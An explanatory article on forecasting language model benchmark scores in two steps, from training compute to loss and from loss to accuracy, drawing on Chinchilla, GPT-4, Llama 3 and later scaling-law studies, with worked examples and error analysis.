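# Two-step forecasting of AI capabilities: from training compute to loss, and from loss to benchmark scores

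## What the method predicts, and Meta's forecast for Llama 3

Two-step forecasting estimates a large language model's test score before the model is trained. A developer first trains a series of small models (ladder models) and extrapolates from their results to estimate how well the large model (the target model) will predict text. The developer then converts that estimate into a test score, using a curve based on models whose scores are already known.

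One reason to want such a forecast is that training large models is expensive. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, pointed out that developers can typically train their largest models only once, so they have to choose the model's size and the amount of data beforehand. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta also used forecasts from small models to choose between mixtures of training data.

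Safety is another reason to forecast capabilities. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI argued that some knowledge of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, make a related kind of forecast. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, they estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. They may give a range or a probability distribution, and must state their assumptions. A European Commission taskforce has discussed how to produce these estimates, possibly by combining those of several companies, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.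 A benchmark forecast could be one input, though a test score is only indirect evidence of risk.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. Lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of ln 8, about 2.08, and one that always gave it a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Researchers measure validation loss on general text held out from training. They measure task loss only on the correct answers to one benchmark's questions, and usually divide it by the length of those answers.

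Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. It is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, making a prediction takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating the adjustments takes about four more. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this shortcut with a detailed count for six models and found that the two agreed to within about 10%.

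A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss, or a score, as a function of compute or of model and data size. The best-known one comes from the same study. The team trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because most sentences can continue in more than one way. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and it shrinks towards zero as the model grows. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The formula is named after Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that the team built to test its conclusions.

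The published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28) are wrong, but a 2026 survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still reprints them. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and estimated E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The Chinchilla team confirmed that its original fitting software had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added further error, inflating the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

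With the corrected constants, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens should have a loss of about 2.53. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, should have a loss of about 1.97. Nearly 5,000 times as much compute therefore lowers the loss by 0.56, which raises the typical probability on the correct token from about 8% to about 14%. Training can't reduce the loss below 1.82, so the part it can remove has fallen by more than three quarters.

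The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and training tokens. On the corrected fit, the loss is lowest at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and a model trained at that ratio is called compute-optimal. Developers often over-train smaller models, using many more tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run.

It is less certain how far the formula holds beyond the models used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that, for training runs with more compute than those in the fit, the errors grew as the gap in compute widened.

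### Why forecasters go through loss

The method forecasts loss first because accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, is hard to forecast by simply plotting it against compute and extending the line. On a multiple-choice test, accuracy has a ceiling at 100% and, in practice, a floor at chance level, the score expected from random guessing. Small models often score near that floor. On WinoGrande, a two-option test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, guessing gives 50%. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 50.8% for ten variants of language model at 10^20 FLOPs. A line extended from scores that close to chance could not have predicted the 87.5% that GPT-4 scored in 2023.

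The same thing happens with harder benchmarks. Small and medium-sized models score close to zero or chance on GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), TriviaQA (trivia questions) and HumanEval (short programming tasks), according to *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026). The loss on the correct answers remains informative, because a model may raise its probability on the right answer from 5% to 20% and still give a wrong one a higher probability. Its accuracy on that question doesn't change, but its loss falls from 3.0 to 1.6.

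Accuracy is also noisy. COPA, a reasoning benchmark, has only 100 questions, so each COPA score in the WinoGrande experiment had a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy varied considerably between checkpoints (snapshots of a model saved during a single training run), particularly for small models, while a measure based on loss generally followed a smoother trend.

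But loss alone does not answer the developer's question. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) contrasts the well-established scaling laws for loss with a much less conclusive literature on specific capabilities. A forecaster therefore needs the second step, from loss to benchmark scores, which works only if models with the same loss get about the same score. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* provides some support for this. Models of different sizes and with different treatments of the training data all fell on one curve when average benchmark results were plotted against validation loss. Some individual tasks depart from the pattern, including some that show emergence, where the score stays near chance in smaller models and then rises sharply.

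### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI had made forecasts for GPT-4 before Meta published its own, but without the intermediate step. It made two separate predictions from compute.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here C is compute and c is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. OpenAI measured loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. The curve closely matched GPT-4's final loss.

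The other concerned HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python functions and tests check them. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of the compute and extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. Like loss in the two-step method, the logarithm shows progress while the pass rate is still tiny, because an improvement from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%.

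The method works only if the small models sometimes succeed, so OpenAI restricted it to problems that every model had solved at least once in many attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the chart for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, and reported that predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The forecast therefore left out the problems where a surprise would have mattered most. To its credit, OpenAI registered the predictions before training finished.

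A later test suggests that three orders of magnitude is a long way to extrapolate a pass rate. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used Pythia, a family of openly available models, and treated its 12-billion-parameter model as the target. Forecasts from compute were useful when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target. When the fit included only smaller models, the error grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. The test covered one model family on one benchmark, and OpenAI had put considerable engineering into making its models scale predictably, so the result may not apply to them.

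### Meta's forecast for Llama 3

In its July 2024 report, Meta applied both steps to Llama 3 405B, then its largest model. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8×10^25 FLOPs.

The benchmark was ARC-Challenge, a set of 2,590 multiple-choice science questions from school tests for pupils of about 8 to 13. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) selected questions that two simple programs both got wrong, one based on text search and the other on which words tend to occur together. One question asks which property of a mineral a person can tell just by looking at it: luster, mass, weight or hardness. Most questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The neural systems that the team tested did not score significantly higher.

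Meta trained its ladder models with between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOPs, and they had between 40 million and 16 billion parameters. At each compute budget, Meta trained models of several sizes, plotted their validation loss against size and fitted a parabola. The lowest point of the parabola marked the compute-optimal model for that budget. By extrapolating the sizes of these optimal models, Meta estimated that its flagship should have 402 billion parameters, which is close to the size it built. Meta also used data from the optimal models to forecast benchmark scores.

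In step 1, Meta fitted a straight line to the optimal models' task loss on ARC-Challenge against training compute and extended it to 3.8×10^25 FLOPs. The compute scale has to be logarithmic, because a line in raw FLOPs would drop below zero long before that point. Unlike the Chinchilla formula, the line has no lower limit, so it can hold only over a limited range.

In step 2, Meta fitted a sigmoid to predict accuracy from task loss. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, and its flat ends suit a score that starts near chance and levels off near 100%. Meta also included the older Llama 2 models in this fit, which had used more training compute than any of the ladder models. The Llama 2 models were trained on different data and used a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so Meta was assuming that the link between task loss and accuracy carries over from one model family to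 the next. To make the forecast, Meta read the target's predicted task loss off the line, then read the matching accuracy off the sigmoid.

Meta called the forecast "quite accurate" and wrote that it only slightly underestimated the flagship model's final score. The report's results table gives that score as 96.1%, plus or minus 1.1 points.

This is evidence that the method can work at large scale, but it is limited. Meta showed a forecast for only one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, although it tested the finished model on dozens. Unlike OpenAI, Meta also did not say in its description of the method that it had fixed its prediction in advance.

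Meta described the extrapolation as covering four orders of magnitude. Only step 1 extrapolated nearly that far, from 10^22 to 3.8×10^25 FLOPs, which is a factor of 3,800, or about 3.6 orders of magnitude. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* states that Llama 3 405B used almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model, so the largest model used in step 2 was within about 1.7 orders of magnitude of the target. A developer without an earlier generation of large models would have had to extend the sigmoid much further.

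The score was also much easier to predict on this benchmark than it would have been on one where the model scored 60%. On a sigmoid that runs from 25% to 100%, the slope at 96% is about a fifth of the slope at the midpoint, so a given error in the predicted task loss shifts the score only a fifth as much. Someone could also have come within 0.2 points of the actual score without the method, by guessing that Meta's flagship would match the 96.3% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 in March 2023.

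Later work on ARC-Challenge has been less encouraging. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an attempt to extrapolate the accuracy of one model, OLMo-3-7B, from earlier to later points in its training. The forecast based on general loss had a typical error of 13 percentage points on ARC-Challenge. The same approach had an error of only 0.1 points on ARC-Easy, which consists of the questions that Clark and colleagues left out of the Challenge set. Meta used task loss and a ladder of separate models, so these results do not directly test its method.

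## How to fit the two curves and chain them

To repeat Meta's exercise, a forecaster has to choose a loss, train and tune the ladder models, fit one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to score, chain the two, and estimate how wrong the result could be. Two papers describe their methods in enough detail to copy. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) forecasts the average score over many benchmarks from validation loss. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) forecasts the score on each benchmark separately from its own task loss.

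### Choosing the loss

Validation loss is the simpler choice because the same number can be used for every benchmark. But the link between validation loss and scores depends on the training data. Gadre and colleagues trained models on three text collections (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb). The models trained on C4 had the lowest loss on held-out C4 text, but they didn't always score better on benchmarks. The team concluded that step 2 probably needs a separate fit for each training set.

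Task loss follows one benchmark more closely. Bhagia and colleagues measured it in bits per byte, using base-2 logarithms and dividing by the answer's length in bytes. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the measure less dependent on the tokenizer.

They tried both kinds of loss on two models from OLMo 2, an openly documented model family, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Averaged over eight benchmarks, predictions from validation loss on C4 were off by about 2 points for the 7B model and 3 to 3.5 for the 13B, compared with 3.8 and 4.2 for predictions from task loss. But task loss was more accurate on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage), which have over 10,000 questions each, so chance affects their results less. The team generally recommended task loss, partly because C4 may have little in common with a new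 benchmark's subject matter.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* also supports using measures tailored to the task. Extrapolating a single training run to 18 times its length gave a typical error of 5.9 percentage points with validation loss and 2.4 with a task-specific proxy.

Task loss requires a correct answer whose probability the forecaster can measure. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) points out that Bhagia's recipe covers only tests where the model ranks a fixed set of answers. A programming test has no obvious choice of loss, because many different programs would pass.

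### Training and tuning the ladder models

Gadre and colleagues needed only five small models for step 1, with between 11 million and 411 million parameters. They trained four of them on 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly compute-optimal, and one on 320. For step 2 they added a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which took about 90% of the ladder's total compute.

Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 ladder models, one for each combination of four sizes (from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters) and four amounts of data (1, 2, 5 and 10 times the compute-optimal amount). The ladder models had the same architecture and data mixture as the two target models and used less than 1% of the targets' combined compute. When the team cut the ladder's compute from 3.2% to 0.1% of the 7B model's, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. For a fixed budget, larger ladder models were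 more likely to help than longer training.

The ladder models also need good hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size. A badly tuned small model has a higher loss than a well-tuned one of the same size, which distorts the fitted curve. Gadre and colleagues trained 435 small models to find four good configurations. Bhagia and colleagues avoided a search by using a published method to scale down the settings of their 7B model.

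In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much tuning matters. They fitted a scaling law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked it on models with up to 268 million. With 4 randomly chosen hyperparameter settings per model size, no law was visible, and with 16 the data were still too noisy to estimate one. A law emerged with 64 settings but was imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

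Small models were affected most because few settings suit them. Only 7.9% of the random settings brought a 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. But the team estimates that 65,536 runs at 4 million parameters take only as much compute as one run at a billion.

I would not treat 256 as a requirement, because Lourie and colleagues searched very wide ranges, including learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1, and a ladder that starts at 190 million parameters should be easier to tune.

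### Step 1: from compute to loss

Meta fitted its line to compute alone, which works if the target model has about as many tokens per parameter as the ladder models. Otherwise compute isn't enough to predict loss, because an over-trained model has a higher loss than a compute-optimal one with the same compute.

Gadre and colleagues dealt with this by rewriting the Chinchilla formula. Let M be the number of training tokens per parameter. Since C = 6ND and M = D/N, the model size is N = √(C/6M) and the amount of data is D = √(CM/6). Substituting these into the formula, and assuming that α and β are equal, gives:

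L(C, M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^−η)·C^−η

Here η is half of α, and a and b are rescaled versions of A and B. Over-training changes the bracketed term but not the exponent on C, so models with different values of M fall on parallel lines in a log-log plot of reducible loss (L − E) against compute. The team saw this pattern for values of M from 20 to 640, but not at 5.

They used this formula to predict the validation loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. The prediction was accurate to within 0.7% and took 1/300 of the compute used to train the model.

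Bhagia and colleagues kept N and D separate and fitted the ordinary Chinchilla formula to each benchmark's task loss. They averaged the last five checkpoints of each ladder model to reduce noise. Newer formulas may extrapolate better. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) raised the sum of the two Chinchilla terms to a fitted power, which typically cut errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

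### Step 2: from loss to score

For the second curve, Gadre and colleagues used an exponential:

Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

Err is the average share of questions that a model gets wrong, and ε is the level it approaches when the loss is very high. The constants k and γ determine how quickly Err falls as the loss falls. For models trained on RedPajama, the fitted values were ε = 0.857, k = 2.21 and γ = 0.715. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens, the first fitted formula gives a loss of about 2.46, and the second converts that loss to an average error of about 48%.

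Bhagia and colleagues followed Meta in using a sigmoid, which they fitted to about 1,400 pairs of task loss and accuracy from checkpoints throughout the ladder models' training. They smoothed the values, dropped the first tenth of each run and added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy, which keeps the curve from fitting poorly when the small models do badly.

Step 2 works only if some of the models score clearly above chance. If they all score near chance, many different sigmoids fit equally well. Meta used the Llama 2 models to provide higher scores. Gadre and colleagues used their 1.4-billion-parameter model, and without it the relative error of their main forecast rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

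The test format matters too. Bhagia and colleagues scored a model by the answer text to which it gave the highest probability. In the more familiar format, where the model is given all the options and picks a letter, models stay near chance until they have several billion parameters. So to forecast MMLU in that format, the team had to use checkpoints from the first quarter to half of the target models' own training.

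### Chaining the curves: a worked example

Suppose that a developer has fitted these two curves for an invented four-option benchmark:

L = 0.60 + 0.40·(C/10^20)^−0.10

Acc = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + exp(20(L − 0.80)))

The loss can't fall below 0.60. Accuracy starts at 25%, which is chance level, and climbs most steeply where the loss is 0.80. To forecast the score at 10^24 FLOPs, the developer first calculates the loss, which is 0.60 + 0.40 × 10^−0.4 = 0.759. Putting 0.759 into the second formula gives an accuracy of 77%.

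| Training compute (FLOPs) | Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy if the loss is 0.02 higher | Accuracy if the loss is 0.02 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.000 | 26.3% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| 10^21 | 0.918 | 31.5% | 29.5% | 34.3% |
| 10^22 | 0.852 | 44.5% | 39.3% | 50.8% |
| 10^23 | 0.800 | 62.3% | 54.9% | 69.7% |
| 10^24 | 0.759 | 77.0% | 70.2% | 82.8% |

As compute grows, the loss falls smoothly by smaller and smaller amounts, while accuracy barely moves at first and then rises quickly. An error of 0.02 in the loss shifts the accuracy forecast by less than 1 point at 10^20 FLOPs, but by 6 to 7 points at 10^24.

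This error is easy to make. Suppose the ladder models cover 10^20 to 10^22 FLOPs, and the developer estimates the lowest possible loss as 0.50 instead of 0.60. A curve with that floor can match the original curve to within about 0.002 across the ladder. But at 10^24 FLOPs it predicts a loss of 0.748 and an accuracy of 80%, 3 points too high. Lourie and colleagues found that estimates of this floor varied greatly between independent samples of small models.

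### How errors pass from step 1 to step 2

The steeper the second curve, the more an error in predicted loss changes the forecast score. In the fits by Bhagia and colleagues, the sigmoid for HellaSwag is about five times as steep at its midpoint as the one for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. An error of 0.01 bits per byte moves the HellaSwag forecast by up to 2.3 points and the CommonsenseQA forecast by up to 0.5. This helps explain why their CommonsenseQA forecast for the 7B model was off by 11.7% for task loss but only 4.2% for accuracy.

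*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports the same sensitivity in a test on ten models. Even with a well-fitted sigmoid, the accuracy forecasts became poor once the test held out enough of the larger models, because small errors in the predicted loss changed the predicted accuracy a lot.

*Meta Models* (2026) gives an idea of how large step 1 errors are in practice. It followed a public training run by Marin, an open model-building project, from about 4% to 15% of the way through. Marin's own scaling law, fitted to four smaller runs, mispredicted the validation loss by 0.058 on average, or about 2.5%. That is about the same relative error as the 0.02 in the worked example.

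Errors in the largest ladder models affect the forecast most. Lourie and colleagues worked this out for a straight-line fit on logarithmic scales, with four evenly spaced model sizes and a target one step beyond the largest. An error at the largest size changes the forecast by the same amount, while an error at the second-smallest size has no effect. By the same formula, if the target is three steps beyond the ladder, an error at the largest size is multiplied by 1.6 in the forecast.

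The errors of the two steps can also cancel. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Bhagia and colleagues missed the 7B model's loss by 11.4%. Step 2 was off by 4.3% even when they gave it the true loss, yet the chained forecast missed by only 1.8%. An accurate final forecast may be luck, so it helps to check each step separately.

### How accurate the two recipes were

Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 17 tasks, using a twentieth of the compute it took to train them. The predictions had relative errors of 0.05% for the model trained on RedPajama, 0.14% for C4 and 2.94% for RefinedWeb.

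The choice of tasks probably helped, because the team kept only those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had already beaten chance by 10 points. This excludes tasks where performance emerges later. The average over all 46 available tasks was also predictable, to within 3%, but an average can hide differences between tasks. The next section covers a later reanalysis of each of the 46 tasks individually.

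Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. The largest error was 82%, on HellaSwag with RefinedWeb. They were also unstable. Leaving the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit reduced that error to 6.5% but raised the error on OpenBookQA with C4 from 17% to 96%.

Bhagia and colleagues forecast single tasks more accurately. Their forecasts for MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA (physical common sense) and Social IQa (social situations), four of the eight benchmarks, came within about 2 points for both target models. Their worst forecasts were for ARC-Challenge, which Meta had forecast well. These were 10 to 11 points too low, or about 17% in relative terms, partly because step 1 had overestimated the task loss. When the team applied the same ladder to a 32-billion-parameter model, errors were larger overall, but the forecasts for HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa still came within 3 points.

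Forecasters can combine the recipes by predicting each task's score from its own loss and then averaging the predictions. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) did this with 17 tasks to predict a model's CORE score, a composite in which guessing scores zero. The forecast was 0.384 and the model scored 0.387.

### Spotting and stating the error

Bhagia and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of task loss on each benchmark over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. A forecaster can do the same before training the target model. If the loss varies a lot between neighbouring checkpoints, the points used to fit the curves are unreliable.

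The four benchmarks with the least noise were the same four that the team forecast to within about 2 points. Across ten benchmarks, the team found a correlation of 0.82 between this noise and the error of step 2 for the 7B model. Without WinoGrande, which had the most noise and the largest error, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.3. The correlation between noise and the error of the complete forecast is also about 0.3, even with WinoGrande included. Low noise is therefore reassuring, but a forecaster can't tell from high noise how large the error will be.

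Errors are clearest in percentage points. Gadre and colleagues reported errors relative to the share of wrong answers, and Bhagia and colleagues relative to the share of right answers. For a model with 80% accuracy, an error of one percentage point is 5% on the first scale and 1.25% on the second.

A close fit to the ladder models is weak evidence of a good forecast. On one set of training runs, Videau and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula missed the loss by 0.8% within the range of the fitted models and by 5.2% far outside it. A better test is to leave out the largest ladder models, forecast their losses from the rest and measure the error. The forecaster can then put the range of losses implied by that error through the second curve. In the worked example, a loss of 0.759 ± 0.02 becomes an accuracy of 70% to 83%, before allowing for any error in the sigmoid itself.

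Recording the forecast in advance also makes its range checkable. *Meta Models* timestamped its forecast with version-control software, though not with an independent registry, and its 90% intervals contained all 14 losses measured afterwards. Its interval for the loss at the end of training was 1.85 to 2.46, but the run crashed before anyone could test it.

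## When lower loss does not predict the score

Converting loss into a score works only if the ladder models already show how the score changes with loss. On some benchmarks, the ladder models' scores stay at chance while the loss falls, or change in ways that the loss can't explain.

### Sudden jumps and harsh metrics

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 2×10^22 FLOPs. On MMLU, models from three families trained with about 10^22 FLOPs did no better than guessing, but those trained with 3 to 5×10^23 did much better.

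Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted no progress. GPT-3's developers had this problem with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored at chance, and they suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3 and no major change of architecture.

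Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring method often creates the jump. Suppose that a test gives credit only if all L tokens of an answer are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer, the results are:

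| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token | Exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

The first improvement cuts the loss by 0.47 and adds 11 points to the score, while the last cuts it by about 0.05 and adds 25 points. A test with few questions makes the jump in score look even sharper, because a model with a true exact-match rate of 0.1% has about an 82% chance of scoring zero on 200 questions.

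Real errors aren't independent, but the prediction held up in tests on GPT-3 models. When the team counted wrong tokens instead of requiring an exact match, performance on multiplication and addition improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. The team also found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

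Forecasting the loss first avoids this jump, but the exact-match score is still hard to forecast because a small error in p has a large effect on it. The score matters because many tasks require an exact answer. Wei and colleagues had already seen loss improve on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks while the scores of small models stayed flat, and they noted that this did not tell them when the scores would rise. Schaeffer and colleagues said they had not ruled out genuine emergence.

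### Loss thresholds

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found jumps in scores that remained when they changed the metric. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of their twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese), models of every size stayed at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2.

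For MMLU and C-Eval, the team also measured the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer. Both showed the same threshold. The Brier score improved before that threshold, but it got no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%.

Part of the MMLU threshold may come from the test format, since Bhagia and colleagues found that small models struggle to pick an answer by its letter. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because the reading test RACE has a similar format and its scores rose from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of the questions explains why scores on the two tests behave differently.

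They trained 28 of the models, with up to 6 billion parameters each, on at most 500 billion tokens per model, and all 28 stayed close to chance on the four benchmarks. A ladder built from these models would have forecast chance-level scores. Leaving out the largest one to test the forecast would not have exposed the problem, because its actual score was also close to chance.

Training small models for longer can help them reach the threshold, since it depends on loss and not on size. But the Chinchilla formula, with the corrected constants, implies that a model with 190 million parameters can't get below a loss of about 2.43, however much data it is trained on, and one with a billion can't get below about 2.16. If a benchmark's threshold were 2.1 on that scale, neither model could reach it. A forecaster also can't reuse the threshold of 2.2 from Du and colleagues, because loss values depend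 on the tokenizer and the training text.

A score can also stay flat because changes on different questions cancel out. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted the questions into ten groups by how difficult they were for small models. On the hardest questions, performance got worse with more compute, then improved. On the easiest, it improved, got worse and improved again. Below the threshold, these trends roughly offset each other.

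One of the hard questions asks in which direction heat *doesn't* flow without external energy, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 18% to the correct option, cold to hot, and 29% to the opposite option, hot to cold, which would be correct without the word "doesn't".

### Why the wrong options matter

Multiple-choice accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a smaller model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and a wrong option 0.015, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The loss on the right answer falls from 3.91 to 3.22, but the larger model chooses the wrong answer. Both probabilities can rise because the smaller model gave more probability to text that wasn't among the options.

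*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* used five model families and twelve benchmarks to calculate, for each question, the correlation between training compute and the log of the probability that models gave to the right answer. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. That share fell to 40% when the researchers divided the probability of the right option by the total for all the options. Converting the result to accuracy weakened the relationship further.

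The Brier score didn't restore predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options. This qualifies the earlier argument about harsh metrics, since a metric that removes an apparent jump can still be hard to forecast.

The team argued that these effects don't average out over a benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can change which answer the model picks. But correlations for single questions don't show how large the error in a benchmark forecast will be. The most accurate forecasts by Bhagia and colleagues used only the loss on correct answers, so the average effect of the wrong options can be stable enough for a forecast.

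ARC-Challenge scores may be especially hard to forecast. A simple word-association program answered all of the benchmark's questions incorrectly, so a small model probably assigns substantial probability to many of the wrong options. One possible remedy is to forecast the probability of each wrong option on each question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but for a given probability of the right option, those of the wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude. The team left open whether such forecasts would work.

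### How often the relationship is predictable

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined each of the 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues' study. They judged that scores on 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as validation loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

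The 39% figure is the share of tasks whose scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as an exponential. It is not the success rate of two-step forecasts, because the team counted sudden rises as irregular even when a sigmoid described them better. Meta used a sigmoid in its forecasts, as did Bhagia and colleagues. However, a sigmoid does not help when a task's scores show no trend. The study is better evidence for checking each task separately than for expecting 39% of forecasts to succeed.

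The relationship between loss and benchmark score also depends on the validation text. When loss was measured on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve on HellaSwag, but when it was measured on computer code, the C4 models scored much better at the same loss. On CoQA, which tests answering questions in a conversation, changing the validation text reversed which models scored better at the same loss. This is probably because RedPajama contains much more code than C4, so models trained on it have a lower loss on code without necessarily being better at conversation.

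Details of the test can also change the trend. As loss fell, CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results but improved steadily in a second set of models, DataDecide. The two projects used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. The DataDecide models showed no trend on BoolQ, but their losses covered too narrow a range to reveal one. Lourie and colleagues excluded Social IQa because an early version of the testing software marked the wrong answers as correct.

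### Keeping the training data fixed

Some of this variation disappears when all the models are trained on the same data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out what shifts the curve relating general loss to task loss. Changing the training data shifted it substantially, and even removing duplicates from one dataset, The Pile, shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer, architecture, model size or optimizer settings usually made little difference.

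Models trained on the same data to the same loss should therefore have about the same loss on a benchmark's correct answers, but this doesn't make their accuracy predictable. A Mamba model in the study never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the fitted curve as closely as it did on other benchmarks.

Du and colleagues found that models with the same training data, tokenizer and architecture got about the same accuracy scores at the same loss, whatever their size. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites a conflicting result from 2023, in which models with nearly identical loss performed quite differently. But Du and colleagues note that the 2023 study tested models after further training on specific tasks, and that its theory covers only models close to the lowest possible loss.

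Even with fixed data, average validation loss may leave out useful information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) questions whether it is enough to predict performance on every task, and instead uses the probabilities that the model gives to individual tokens.

These results suggest that a developer who changes the data mixture after training the ladder should recheck the curves. They aren't a direct test of Meta's use of Llama 2 models, because Meta's second curve mapped task loss to accuracy, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied how general loss relates to task loss.

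### Giving small models hints

*Hinted Scaling Laws*, published in November 2026, proposes a way to learn from models that score near zero on a benchmark. The method is to make the benchmark easier in small steps, measure how the models' scores change, and use the pattern to predict a larger model's unaided score.

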